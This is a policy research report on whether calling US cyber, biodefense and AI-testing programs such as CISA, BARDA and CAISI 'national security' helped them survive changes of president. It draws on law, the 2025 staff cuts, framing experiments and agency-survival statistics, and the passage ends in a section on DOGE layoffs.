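# Did a national security label protect US cybersecurity and biodefense programs when administrations changed?

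## What it means for a security program to survive a change of president

Some people who work on US AI policy prefer to present their proposals as national security measures because they expect such measures to outlast the administration that adopts them. The country took a similar approach to cybersecurity and biodefense (protection against disease outbreaks, especially deliberate ones) after the attacks of September 2001. It built civilian programs for both, and successive administrations justified them as national defense even where a health department ran them. The presidency has since passed from one party to the other four times, so we can check that expectation against what happened to these programs.

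Some writers on AI policy have expected a national security label to help protect programs when administrations change. Days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Shaw (2025) considered the future of a memorandum on AI and national security that President Biden had issued three months earlier. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw wrote that one reason to think parts of it would last was that national security policy has traditionally carried over from one administration to the next. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same transition, advised AI safety projects to "lean into" their common ground with national security, and added that Republicans are less likely to seek cuts to defense than to civilian agencies. In May 2026, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Trump and Biden White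 Houses on AI, called for mandatory safety audits and tighter chip export controls in the *New York Times*. They based their case on the national security implications of AI, according to a summary by AI Law Wiki (2026).

The hope that a security argument will persuade the current government is different from the hope that whatever that government adopts will still be working after a change of president. A program could easily be adopted and then fail under the next government. The point about defense budgets concerns the Department of Defense, so it may not apply to the cyber and biodefense programs or the federal office that tests AI models, which are in civilian departments.

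### Framing, durability and four measures of survival

Security framing means justifying a program mainly as protection against attackers or threats to the nation, rather than as health, safety or consumer policy. A program is durable to the extent that it keeps its legal existence, funding, staff and function after the administration that created it leaves office.

A program's legal existence, funding, staff, and function can each fail separately, so whether it survived rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A program exists legally if a law, or an order still in force, provides for it. Its funding is the money Congress has enacted, regardless of what the president requested. Its staff are the people actually at work. It functions if it still does the job it was set up to do and someone acts on the results. Function is the hardest of the four to measure because no budget table records it.

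The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, survived if the test is whether the agency still exists, but might not have if the test is influence. In mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center was not under threat, had about $15 million for the year and was still testing models. But it had played only a peripheral part when the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, a decision close to the kind the center exists to inform.

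Staff figures also need care because sources count different things. Budget documents count full-time equivalents (FTEs), which measure staff time, so two half-time employees count as one FTE. Personnel records usually count them as two people. Both figures differ from the number of authorized positions, which are the posts an agency has permission to fill. An agency can lose a third of its people without losing any authorized positions.

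### What Congress gives a program

A US program normally starts with an authorization, a law that permits the government to run the program and may set its powers, spending ceiling and expiry date. The money comes from a separate law, an appropriation, which usually covers one fiscal year (1 October to 30 September, named after the year in which it ends). When Congress misses the October deadline, it often passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies for a limited time. Congress can also make an advance appropriation, which provides money now for use in later years, so that for a while the program doesn't have to compete for funding each year.

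The president sends Congress a budget request each year, but Congress may ignore it. Headlines about a program "losing" half its budget often describe a request that never became law.

Many authorizations contain a sunset, a date on which the law or one of its powers expires unless Congress renews it. Sunsets became common only after the Second World War. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) cites 1965 testimony in which the federal budget director estimated that 95 percent of programs had long-term or indefinite authorization at the end of the war. Twenty years later, about a third of the budget depended on laws that Congress had to renew every year.

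A program can often continue after its authorization expires. The requirement to authorize before appropriating comes from the internal rules of the House and Senate, not the Constitution. If Congress funds a program whose funding authorization has lapsed, the appropriation is enough legal basis to continue it, unless Congress has shown that it wants the program to end. Congress can also authorize a program and give it little or no money, in which case, as Saturno explains, the agency still has its legal duties but lacks the means to perform them. Congress must reenact an expired legal power or protection, such as a shield against lawsuits for companies that share information with the government, because funding alone does not restore it.

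### What a president can do alone

On paper, Congress has more power than the president to decide whether an agency survives. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) explains that the executive branch may not eliminate an agency that a statute established. The main precedent dates from 1973, when President Nixon announced that he would request no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, and its head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal court blocked the shutdown because Congress had required the programs to continue, and a budget request could not override that requirement. There is little case law on the question, though, and the 1973 ruling came from a district court.

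Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit reorganization plans, most of which took effect unless one or both chambers voted them down. Presidents submitted more than a hundred. That power has lapsed, but in December 2025 bills to revive it were before both chambers, and a House committee had approved one of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025).

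Even without that power, a president can change a lot, including anything a predecessor did by executive order or presidential memorandum. Presidents can issue and revoke both without permission from Congress. Shaw noted that Trump could rescind Biden's AI memorandum on his first day, even though it concerned security.

The White House staff is nearly as easy to rearrange. A 1947 statute created the National Security Council (NSC) and names the president and certain senior officials as its members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. But each president decides how to organize the staff who do the council's daily work. That staff has numbered as many as four hundred and was roughly 150 under Trump, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. A president can therefore eliminate an office within the staff while the council itself, which has "national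 security" in its name and was created by statute, continues.

Inside the departments, an office's survival depends heavily on whether Congress wrote it into law. Many offices exist only because a department head set them up under general management powers, and a later head can use the same powers to merge or move them. Congress may also write some flexibility into the statute. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one agency to another in 2003 and back in 2005.

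A president can also reduce a program's staff without a new law, by freezing hiring, offering employees money to leave, ordering layoffs (which the civil service calls reductions in force) or leaving posts empty. Layoffs must follow procedures set by Congress. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), for example, which a 2022 law requires the White House to have, still existed legally while its posts stood empty.

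### The staff cuts of 2025

The second Trump administration used these tools together and on a scale without recent precedent. The fullest tally is in *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The think tank is critical of the cuts, but it uses the government's own personnel data. Federal civilian employment fell by about 220,000, or nearly 10 percent, between January and November 2025, although Congress had funded staffing and administration for fiscal year 2025 at roughly the previous year's level, in a bill the president signed.

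Most of the people who left did so under pressure or inducement rather than through formal layoffs. More than 150,000 reportedly accepted a deferred resignation offer, which gave them up to nearly eight months of paid leave. About 17,000 were laid off. Agencies also dismissed at least 7,000 probationary employees, typically people with less than two years in a job, and a federal judge later ruled those dismissals illegal. The Congressional Research Service reported that some of these employees received reinstatement notices after court orders, so it is uncertain how many lost their jobs permanently. A hiring freeze across most of government kept many of the vacated posts empty.

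The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, shows that an appropriation can do little to protect a workforce. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the foundation's funding by 57 percent, while Congress was considering a bipartisan bill that would cut it by 3 percent. By then, the foundation had already lost 28 percent of its staff in under a year.

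Homeland Security lost 2 percent of its staff and Defense lost 8 percent of its civilians, compared with 14 percent at Commerce and 18 percent at Health and Human Services. These figures seem to suggest that the security label helped, but department averages are a poor guide to any single program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, lost 14 percent. Defense lost twice the share that the president's budget had proposed, and a larger share than Veterans Affairs or NASA. The main federal biodefense programs are in Health and Human Services, which lost the largest share of the four departments.

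Courts and Congress pushed back, mostly after people had left. In July 2025 the Supreme Court let the layoff order go ahead while litigation continued. Howe's *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to implement plans* explains that the justices thought the order itself probably lawful and did not rule on any agency's particular plan. The legality of those plans was still in dispute a year later, when the plaintiffs filed new motions over the Department of Agriculture, according to *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* by NRDC, one of the plaintiffs. In the continuing resolution of November 2025, Congress banned further layoffs, but only while the resolution was in force, and reversed about 4,000 firings from the government shutdown that had just ended. *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the administration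 gave up the policy behind those firings in a settlement with unions.

Two rulings from 2026 affect anyone designing a program now. In June the Supreme Court held that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. That removes what used to be the standard way to keep a regulator independent of the White House. In October a federal district judge gave ordinary civil servants a better result, rejecting the argument that the president's constitutional powers allow firings that bypass civil service law, according to Wagner (2026) in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. That decision comes from a single trial court and doesn't address hiring freezes or buyouts.

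### The programs

Most of the evidence comes from the programs in the table. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber defense agency. Project BioShield buys medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays for the late stages of their development.

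| Program | Created | Legal basis | Department | Presidents served under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | 2004 | Project BioShield Act | Health and Human Services, with Homeland Security | G. W. Bush, Obama, Trump, Biden, Trump |
| BARDA | 2006 | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act | Health and Human Services | G. W. Bush, Obama, Trump, Biden, Trump |
| NSC pandemic directorate | 2016 | President's decision | White House | Obama, Trump (until 2018), Biden (from 2021), Trump |
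| CISA | 2018 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act | Homeland Security | Trump, Biden, Trump |
| OPPR | 2022 (opened 2023) | PREVENT Pandemics Act | White House | Biden, Trump |
| CAISI | 2023 (as the AI Safety Institute) | Standing powers of the Commerce Department | Commerce | Biden, Trump |

CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, outlived the repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Many people had assumed that the order created the institute and that the two would end together. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* pointed out that the Commerce Department had set it up under powers it already held. Because the department created the institute on its own authority, it can also close it.

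### Why the label is hard to isolate

Even if the programs in the table lasted better than comparable civilian ones, the security label would not necessarily be the reason. Programs that politicians call defense also tend to have their own statutes, contractors with an interest in the next budget, and votes from both parties, and any of these might keep a program going without the label.

Nor can one simply compare programs with the same kind of statute and credit whatever difference remains to the label, because the label may have helped to produce the statute. Late in 2024 members of both parties tried to make the AI Safety Institute permanent before Trump took office. One possible vehicle, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. A measure with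 a plausible claim to be about security can ride on that bill, and a consumer protection measure has a harder time getting aboard. To hold the statute constant is then to throw away part of the label's effect, while to ignore the statute is to give the label credit for work that the law did. (In this instance the ride did not come off. A House committee was still advancing a bill to write the center into law in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.)

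The evidence is also limited because it covers only six programs, and OPPR and CAISI have each been through just one handover. Every handover since 2001 has changed the party in power, so a new president's ordinary wish to reorganize can't be distinguished from hostility to the other party's work. Three of the four handovers brought Donald Trump into or out of office, so some of what looks like a general pattern may be specific to him.

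## Why a security label might protect a program, and tests of whether it wins support

Securitization theory is the best-known academic account of what happens when leaders call something a security matter. Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen began to develop it in the late 1980s, and Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone, usually a political leader, presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state. An audience must also accept the claim, as a summary on E-International Relations stresses. If it does, the issue moves out of ordinary politics and leaders can break procedures that would normally bind them.

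A program outside ordinary politics might escape the yearly fight over money and a new president's urge to reorganize. But the theory explains how governments come to take exceptional measures and does not predict how long they last. Its inventors also did not recommend the practice. They worried that widening the idea of security could produce excessive responses outside legal and political limits, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

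The health policy article *The Global Health Policies of the EU and its Member States* makes the claim about duration more directly. It describes a security frame as motivating long-term action, since a country that wants lasting security has to keep paying for it. It also notes that security concerns steer money toward infectious disease and away from other health problems. So the label might preserve a program while narrowing what it does.

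### Votes across party lines and fear of blame

Two further arguments for protection come from American politics. The first is that votes on defense cross party lines. Myrick's 2021 article *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* explains why many scholars expected this. Presidents have intelligence that their opponents lack, so opponents tend to defer to them in a crisis. Both parties also know that they will take turns in office, so each has a reason to choose moderate policies that the other will keep. The usual example is the annual defense policy bill, which normally passes with votes from both parties. But the bill only authorizes spending and does not provide the money.

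The other argument is about blame. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A member of Congress who votes to close a biodefense office may see that vote in an opponent's advertisement after the next outbreak, while a vote to keep the office carries little political risk. This seems plausible, but politicians should fear blame mainly for acts that voters can see. Closing an agency makes news, while leaving a third of its posts empty usually doesn't. So even if the argument is right, it gives more reason to expect a program to keep its statute and headline budget than to keep its staff or function.

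### Why the label might fail or backfire

Some evidence suggests that the urgency of a security crisis fades within weeks. Myrick matched security crises with 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 and measured the gap between the two parties' approval of the president. During a crisis the gap narrowed by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next survey, typically a week or two later, the effect had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Crises that led to violence may have had more lasting effects, but polarization in Congress and the approach of an election explained far more of the gap than any threat did. Approval of a president is only a rough proxy for willingness to fund a program, but a feeling of unity that fades within a month seems unlikely to sustain a program for twenty years.

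A security program also depends on what the sitting president considers a threat, and presidents differ about that. In an interview with Duke Today (2020), Myrick cited Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran that the Obama administration had helped negotiate. The agreement clearly concerned national security, but the two presidents disagreed about whether it made the country safer. Congress had never made it a statute or treaty, so Trump could leave it on his own authority.

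That case points to a tension in securitization theory. If the label works by freeing leaders from normal procedure, it gives the next leader the same freedom, which can be used to end the program. Some evidence suggests that security framing moves decisions toward the top. *Governing health through security in the Philippines*, which draws on 25 interviews with people inside and outside government, found that treating health as security reinforced centralized decision-making and brought military and security actors into health policy. The interviews come from one country with a very different government, but a similar mechanism may be at work when a new US president rearranges the NSC staff.

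A security label can also create opposition when a program affects domestic speech or business. CISA acquired many of its opponents when its work defending elections against foreign manipulation came to involve what Americans post online. Businesses can also use security arguments against the rules that a security program would enforce. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Google invoked national security and competition with China in their submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. It argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation." Advocates who frame AI safety rules as security measures may therefore strengthen the case for fewer rules.

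### Other reasons a program might last

Political scientists have several explanations for why programs last that don't depend on a security label. One is legal insulation. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that the winners of a political fight know they will eventually lose power, so they write detailed rules into law to bind their successors. Their opponents usually help shape the same law and press for features that will hamper the agency. The resulting agency may be very hard to abolish and not very good at its job. David Lewis later argued that agencies last longer when Congress places them further from presidential control, for instance under a board with fixed terms and members from both parties. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on firing agency heads weakened that kind of protection but left statutory duties in place.

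Eric Patashnik looked instead at who would lose if a policy ended. In a 2008 book on what happens to reforms after Congress passes them, he contrasted airline deregulation, which lasted because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it, with the 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes but left few organized groups with a reason to keep them closed. Later Congresses opened new ones. On this view, a biodefense program should last if manufacturers have built factories to supply it, and a cyber program should last if states and towns rely on its free services.

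The remaining explanation is political alignment, meaning that programs do well under presidents and Congresses that like them and badly under others. The label would matter only if it changed who liked the program.

These explanations predict different damage when a hostile president arrives. The predictions in the table are inferences from the arguments above.

| Explanation | Legal existence | Funding | Staff | Function |
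|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security label | Survives under either party, even without a statute | Holds up better than funding for similar health or consumer programs | Escapes the cuts made elsewhere | Continues while the threat seems real |
| Legal insulation | Survives if a statute requires the program | Most secure where Congress has provided money for several years | Can fall, since the president controls hiring | Specific legal duties continue; discretionary work may stop |
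| Beneficiaries | Survives if organized groups would lose by closure | Steadiest for contracts and grants | Less secure than contracts | Continues where outsiders rely on the service |
| Political alignment | Ends quickly if the president alone created the program | Falls if the president's allies in Congress agree | Falls soon after a hostile president arrives and recovers under a friendly one | Changes with the president's priorities |

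A program's survival under a friendly president does little to distinguish the four explanations, because all of them predict it. Cases in which the president dislikes the program are more informative. If an office with a security mission but no statute outlasts such a president, that supports the label explanation. If a security program and a consumer program with equally strong statutes fare equally well, the law probably protected them. Many cases will be harder to interpret. If a program keeps its contracts but loses half its staff, that fits the beneficiary explanation well, but it could also result from a statute that requires purchases and leaves staffing to the president.

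### Experiments on security framing

Researchers have rarely tested whether a security label helps programs last, but they have tested whether it wins support, mostly using climate change. In December 2010, Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three articles of about 610 words, which stressed the environmental, public health or national security aspects of climate change. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The security article produced the most anger overall and the health article the least, the team reported in 2012. Among readers who doubted or dismissed climate change, a group that leans conservative, the two sentences that provoked the most anger were both about national security, and one cited a Pentagon review. The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt that the article was using a value they held dear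 to promote a cause they rejected. The main results cover emotional reactions. In a footnote, they noted that anger's influence on support for cutting US emissions varied among groups of readers, but they did not report how many supporters the security frame gained or lost.

Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, asked about policy more directly. In March 2015 they recruited American adults through Amazon's online labor market and used 1,053 responses. One group read nothing. The others read a paragraph that framed climate change as a matter of security, human rights or environmental science, with or without an official source. People then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 7.14, and no frame produced a statistically significant increase. Republicans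 who saw a frame with its source gave ratings about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing.

The results don't show that the security label caused that drop. The largest fall was among people who read the environmental paragraph, which named the National Academy of Sciences, and each group had only about 150 people, so the estimates for Republicans alone are uncertain. When Singh and Swanson asked people to rank climate against other global issues instead of rating it, the frames had no detectable effect on Republicans. They also cite earlier experiments in which security frames shifted opinion on clean energy and immigration. Together, these findings suggest that a security frame sometimes helps, but they are weak evidence that it wins over conservatives.

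The source of a warning may matter more than its content. In June 2019, Myrick assigned 2,500 American adults either to read nothing or to read a short report on the threat from China, which she attributed to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes toward China moved closer together when she attributed the report to experts, and further apart when she attributed it to the administration. Neither version reduced the parties' dislike of each other.

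Other researchers repeated the design in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a warning from the Biden administration. This time the warnings raised support for tougher policies toward China in both parties, whoever delivered them. The only statistically significant difference in how the parties responded was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it narrowed the gap between them. The researchers attributed the results to the parties' broad agreement about China by 2023. If so, a security argument works across party lines when both parties already believe in the threat and an advocate has the least need for it.

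### Evidence on AI and pandemics

The closest thing to a test of a security label on people who make AI policy used economic competitiveness, a related concern. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a field experiment with emails about AI policy sent to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Legislators in both parties engaged with messages about ethical harm as much as with messages about competitiveness, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

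*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 members of the US public in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which came closest to presenting AI risk as a security issue, had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure whether any of them changed people's minds.

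*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll from June 2026, allows a rougher comparison between security and safety. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Fifty-nine percent supported testing AI models for national security risks, while 65 percent supported a formal safety review, which the question likened to checks on other products that affect public safety. Republicans supported the two almost equally, at 65 percent for the security version and 66 percent for the safety version. Among Democrats, 56 percent supported the security version and 64 percent supported the safety version. In this poll, the security label did not raise support among Republicans and may have lowered it among Democrats.

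The questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) differed in more than the label, which is a reason for caution. The security question described tests the government was already running with companies and included a warning about too much government influence over private firms. The safety question described a possible executive order and included a warning about red tape. Either difference might explain the gap. A third question, on mandatory safety tests before release, drew 72 percent support in each party, but it also mentioned stopping bad actors from weaponizing AI. Voters may not separate safety from security as clearly as advocates do.

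The argument that the US must develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China has persuaded officials more than voters. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), written for Fox News, reported a poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) likewise found that a majority supported stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. Yet RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public seems to regard winning the AI race as a top national priority. These results are compatible, because people can want the country to lead and still prefer caution when asked to choose between the two.

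In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between AI policies with varying features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation in every field studied, including military AI.

The work on pandemics consists of case studies rather than randomized tests. Singh and Swanson cite one which found that officials and health practitioners won more political attention for influenza, and prompted policy changes, by presenting it as a security threat. *Health security* (2025) accepts that framing HIV/AIDS as a security issue brought in money that helped recipient countries, but asks why calling it an urgent public health problem had not been enough. Both examples concern winning attention and money initially, rather than keeping them.

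### Why public support does not show that a program will last

The experiments have the same limit. Respondents read a message once and answer within minutes, usually without hearing from the other side, while a program has to keep its support for years as opponents make their case. Voters also don't decide how many people CISA employs or whether a White House office has a director. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, cite research showing that elites and institutions largely determine policy when an issue ranks low among voters' concerns, as AI did in their surveys.

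Public opinion could still protect a program indirectly if politicians expect voters to punish them for ending it. But support in a poll is weak evidence that voters would do so, because people can favor a program without noticing when it shrinks. In the June 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and a similar share of Republicans wanted Congress to authorize the federal office that tests AI models. That office, CAISI, still had no statute of its own.

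## What statistics on agency and program survival show

Several political scientists have counted the agencies, programs and executive orders that the government ended, and compared the conditions under which they ended or continued. None of these studies tested a security label directly, and the agency data stop in 1997, before CISA, BARDA or the other programs in question existed. But the studies show how much a change of president normally endangers programs, which provides a baseline for judging whether a security label protects them.

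### How to read a hazard rate

Many of these studies report a hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose 100 programs each face a 5 percent risk of termination every year. About 95 would remain after one year, 90 after two, and 66 after eight, the length of two presidential terms. If the yearly risk were 7.5 percent, about 54 would remain after eight years.

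The second risk is 50 percent higher than the first, but it leaves only 12 fewer survivors out of 100 programs. A rise in the hazard rate therefore tends to sound larger than the resulting change in survival over a term or two. Small yearly differences add up, though, and after thirty years the two risks would leave about 21 and 10 of the 100 programs.

An agency's real risk of ending varies with its age and with politics. Researchers often use a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a condition, such as having a president from the other party, multiplies the yearly risk. The model can also include agencies that still existed when the data ended, by counting them as having lasted at least that long.

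### Agencies created since 1946

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study undercounted how many agencies had ended. He examined agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended, which became the best-known evidence for political scientists' long-held belief that agencies almost never die. Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this method missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Judging security programs by the ones that exist today likewise leaves out those that have ended.

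Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ended, although the article gives the figure as 62 percent.

Politics explained much of the risk. An agency's hazard rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. Applying that increase to the illustrative 5 percent risk above would leave about 50 of 100 programs after eight years instead of 66. The hazard rate was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared power. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

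Agencies fared worst when they were created while one party controlled the whole government and later faced a government wholly controlled by the other. Such agencies were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years. Project BioShield, BARDA, CISA and OPPR all fit that description, and Congress has abolished none of them. That is mildly encouraging, but four programs are a very small sample, and both parties had voted for the laws that created them. Lewis's measures record which party was in power but don't capture that kind of agreement.

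The data include defense agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, but Lewis did not estimate whether they lasted longer than others. A robustness check that added the size of each agency's budget is also less informative about them, because many defense and foreign affairs agencies had no budget line of their own. The sample in that check fell from 423 agencies to 247.

The wartime estimate is more relevant to the question of security. Across all types of agency, the hazard rate was about two and a half times as high during the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars as in peacetime. Lewis attributes this to presidents reorganizing the government to mobilize for war. The Department of Homeland Security, created after September 2001, falls outside the data but fits the pattern because it absorbed existing agencies. A security emergency may increase support for a mission while making the agency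 responsible for it less likely to stay intact.

### How much legal insulation helps

In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) returned to the same data to test the theory that agencies last longer when Congress shields them from the president. He estimated that an agency created by statute was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years than one created by executive action, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last fifty years.

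The table gives Lewis's estimates for three other characteristics. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) normally reviews an agency's budget request before Congress sees it.

| Characteristic | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal OMB budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |
| Regulates private activity | About 48% | About 25% |

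Agencies whose boards had to include members of both parties were more than twice as likely as others to last fifty years. The result for fixed terms was weaker and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Agencies run by a commission were less durable than those with a single head, unless the law also gave the commissioners fixed terms and required a balance of parties.

The security programs have few of these protections. CISA, BARDA and OPPR are established by statute, but they are ordinary parts of the executive branch. About 9 percent of agencies do not go through normal budget review, and most of these are government corporations or bodies that belong to Congress or the courts. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is also in this group, and its leaders serve fixed terms. So Congress has sometimes given a consumer agency stronger legal protection than the civilian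 security programs have.

The estimate for regulators shows that an agency's type of work can predict its survival even after accounting for its legal structure. Lewis did not include a similar estimate for defense or security agencies, which would be the most direct test of whether their mission protects them.

The study also cannot fully separate a law's effect from the effect of the support that produced it. Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, and those might have lasted anyway. Lewis's results held after controlling for political conditions when each agency was created, such as whether the parties shared power, but the analysis did not directly measure each agency's support from the groups it served.

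### Programs and later Congresses

An agency can survive while Congress ends many of the programs it runs. In their 2010 article *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programs established between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the partisan makeup of Congress after a program was enacted strongly influenced how long it lasted and how much money it received.

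This gives Congress a larger role than Lewis's first study did. In that study, a new House majority clearly mattered only when the White House had also changed hands and one party controlled both. The results may differ because programs depend on Congress for money every year, while a president can often reorganize an agency without asking Congress. The 2010 study covered only domestic programs, so it can't show whether defense programs fared differently. Its main lesson for a biodefense or cyber program is that a friendly president may not be enough if the coalition in Congress has changed.

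### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders stay on the books, even though presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders at will. In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 and found that, excluding ceremonial orders, 74 percent had never been revoked. Presidents revoked only 11 percent in the presidential term after the one in which the orders were issued. The chance of revocation in that term rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party.

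Revocation often has little to do with party conflict. Most revoked orders were revoked by a president of the same party as the one who issued them, and 29 percent by the same president who had signed them. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. An order that was never revoked may also have stopped mattering decades ago.

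Lowande and Poznansky built on Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), which used survival analysis to study revocations between 1937 and 2013. The data supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on its own features and partly on the politics it later faces. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, Thrower found that presidents were less likely to revoke orders on foreign policy, a feature that bears on security.

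That finding is less certain than it looks. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky reported errors in Thrower's data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. Correcting the errors left Thrower's main results on political control broadly similar, but those results could change in size or direction depending on which control variables the model included. Reagan's mass revocation accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations in the original data.

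Lowande and Poznansky therefore tested only whether an order was revoked in the next presidential term. In their main model, the odds of revocation were about 12 percent lower for foreign policy orders, a difference that could be due to chance. Without Franklin Roosevelt's orders, the odds were about 23 percent lower and the difference was statistically significant. These results are the closest these studies come to estimating a security advantage, and they suggest a modest one at best. Foreign policy is also a poor stand-in for civilian cyber defense or vaccine development, which involve domestic agencies and companies.

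An order can stay in force while its content changes. *Between Two Fires* analyzed 2,951 orders issued between 1955 and 2013 and counted amendments as well as revocations. Presidents were less likely to revoke foreign policy orders but more likely to amend them. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reports that in 2025, for example, Trump amended two cybersecurity orders, Obama's 13694 and Biden's 14144, under a title that referred to sustaining "select efforts." Both orders remained in force, so a study that counted only revocations would omit Trump's changes.

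### Actions that are hard to undo

Lowande and Poznansky mainly examined whether an order makes a change that a later president can't easily reverse. They identified orders that release, move or alter government property, or assign property or people to a particular purpose. Examples include selling land and publishing a secret document. Presidents eventually revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others. After controlling for political conditions, the researchers found that these orders were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

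Defense orders were less likely to have such effects than orders overall, at about 27 percent of 875 orders compared with 41 percent. The figure was about 10 percent for technology and 3 percent for health, the subjects closest to AI policy and biodefense. Many defense orders revise rules, such as the manual for military trials, and the next president can revise them again. An order that only tells agencies to form a task force or write recommendations is also easy to reverse, regardless of the threat it cites.

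The detention center at Guantánamo Bay shows how a security measure can last when it creates conditions that are hard to reverse. President Obama ordered the center closed, but that required moving the detainees elsewhere. In 2009 the Senate voted 90 to 6 against transferring them to the United States, and Congress used the annual defense policy bill to restrict federal spending on transfers. Lowande and Poznansky quote a former Bush administration official who attributed the resistance to "not in my backyard" syndrome.

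Fear of blame helped protect this policy, because voters would have noticed detainees arriving in their state. A biodefense program's closest equivalent to the detainees might be a stockpile already bought or a factory already built, which would remain even if a new president stopped further purchases.

### What termination records miss

Records of when agencies ended can mislead about whether their work ended. Lewis's data count the National Biological Service as terminated, although most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The data also count as terminated four narcotics agencies that closed when the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, even though the change reflected a stronger commitment to enforcing drug laws.

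The more important error here is the opposite one, counting an agency as alive when it still exists in law but has lost most of its staff. OPPR would count as a survivor even with every post empty, if it was large enough to appear in the data. Lewis left out programs and offices too small for the government's directory, so the data would probably have omitted a White House pandemic directorate and its closure. The survival studies therefore cover legal existence, the first of the four measures, and provide much less evidence about staff or function.

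In February 2025 Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, looked at staff layoffs instead. He asked whether the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team Trump set up on returning to office, had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* repeated his analysis with slightly updated data on 118 agencies and got nearly the same result.

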